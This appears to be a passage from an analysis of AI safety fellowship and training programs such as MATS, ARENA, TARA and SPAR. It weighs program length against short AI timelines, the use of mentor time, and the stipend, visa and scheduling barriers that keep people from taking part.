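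Even a fellow's own answer doesn't settle what difference the program made. One mentor told Rocket and colleagues that at least one of their two fellows had probably had another offer within MATS. Without this mentor, the program would have had two fewer people, but one or both of these fellows might still have taken part.

### When AI progress is fast

People who expect AI to transform or take over research within a few years may care more about the time a program takes than the pay they give up. If their work can make a difference for only three more years, a five-month program takes up about a seventh of that time.

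Training can still be worthwhile if it makes participants more productive in their remaining time. The table shows how much more productive they would have to become for a program to make up for the time it takes. It assumes that they produce nothing useful during the program and could otherwise have started safety research immediately.

| Time left for useful work | 5-week program | 12-week program | 5-month program |
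|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 30% | 71% |
| 3 years | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| 10 years | 1% | 2% | 4% |

With ten years left, almost any decent program makes up for the time it takes. With three years left, a five-month program has to raise a newcomer's output by 16% to do so, which is still a modest gain to expect from good mentoring. Program length becomes a serious objection only when about a year is left, and even then it might rule out a five-month program but not a five-week one.

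Both assumptions also overstate what fellows give up to train. Fellows do research while they learn, and many couldn't have started a research job right away. The Alignment Research Center, for example, expects to offer immediate full-time positions only to people with a clear research record. Without the fellowship, people who lack such a record might spend the three months applying for jobs and being rejected.

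Fast progress also makes the slow route through TARA and SPAR a bigger sacrifice for someone who has already decided to change careers, because for half a year they spend their working week on something other than AI safety.

The usual objection to speed is that unprepared researchers use up other people's time. In winter 2023-24, 74% of MATS mentors would otherwise have spent their mentoring time on the same projects they pursued outside the program. For 20%, taking one more fellow would have meant less time for their existing ones. After the summer 2023 program, MATS concluded that some fellows were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them. Saving a beginner a month can easily take several days of a senior researcher's time, which is also scarce if timelines are short.

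Jobs are also scarce, but employers can protect themselves against unprepared people better than mentors can. The Alignment Research Center invites people for visits of one to three months and expects to offer full-time positions to between a third and a half of them. An unprepared visitor is therefore unlikely to take a job from a better candidate, though at least half of the visitors will take up staff attention without joining.

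The reply is a good argument for preparing people before they meet a mentor, but a weaker one for longer fellowships. MATS itself responded to the problem by selecting applicants more strictly. Beginners could also learn the basics at a bootcamp or in Saturday classes, where one teacher can help many people at once, and arrive at a fellowship ready to use a mentor's time well. A longer fellowship would give them more of a mentor's time, but that would include weeks when they mostly need help with PyTorch.

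### Who can't take part

Each format excludes different people. ARENA is hard for anyone without savings, since participants have to keep paying rent and loans at home for five weeks without a salary. It also prefers people who can attend everything after the optional first week, so a participant can't easily go back to work for a few days in the middle.

Participants in free programs may still have to pay for travel. ML4Good covers tuition, accommodation and meals, but participants generally pay for their own travel, with some financial support available. ARBOx houses people from outside Oxford and may help with travel. For someone who lives a long flight away, airfare could be the largest expense of attending an eight-day camp.

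Immigration rules exclude others. Anthropic, whose program pays the most, can't currently sponsor visas, and its fellows must already be allowed to work in the US, the UK or Canada and must live there during the program. MATS's visas for Berkeley require full-time participation. A parent from Brazil who could manage only 20 hours a week would therefore have to join remotely or from London, where MATS doesn't offer visa support.

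Part-time programs don't work for everyone either. TARA's Saturday schedule doesn't suit nurses and shop workers with weekend shifts, or people who keep Saturday as a day of rest, and participants need to live near one of its cities. SPAR is online and flexible, but it doesn't guarantee pay, so someone with a second job in the evenings can't easily give it up for research.

Participants' ratings can't measure any of this. Fellows in a recent MATS cohort gave the program an average of 9.4 out of 10, with a median of 10, but that average excludes everyone who couldn't get leave, find childcare or afford to come. If MATS stopped paying stipends, the rating might stay at 9.4, because the people who needed the money would no longer be in the program to rate it.

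Surveys about money have the same flaw. MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, and the average was $2,160 a month. 35% said they would have joined without a stipend, and a later MATS analysis of its alumni put the share at 30%. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't hear from people who hadn't joined because the stipend was too low. Alumni also knew how much they had gained from the program when they answered, which an applicant can't know.

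MATS used the first survey to cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, a rate that would have satisfied 85% of the alumni it asked. The saving paid for about 18 more fellows, so the winter cohort of 63 would have been about 45 at the old rate. If 15% of those 45 had turned down the lower stipend, MATS would have lost about seven people and been able to fund 18 more. That looks like a good trade, but the estimate covers only people similar to past fellows. MATS had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the stipend, and it had no way of counting the others.

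Programs could find out more by asking everyone who turns down a place why, as ARENA has partly done. People who never apply are harder to reach, but TARA's organizers found some of them by interviewing promising people before designing a course. Any program could ask people at a conference or in an introductory discussion group whether they could take a full-time place and, if not, how many weeks or hours they could manage.
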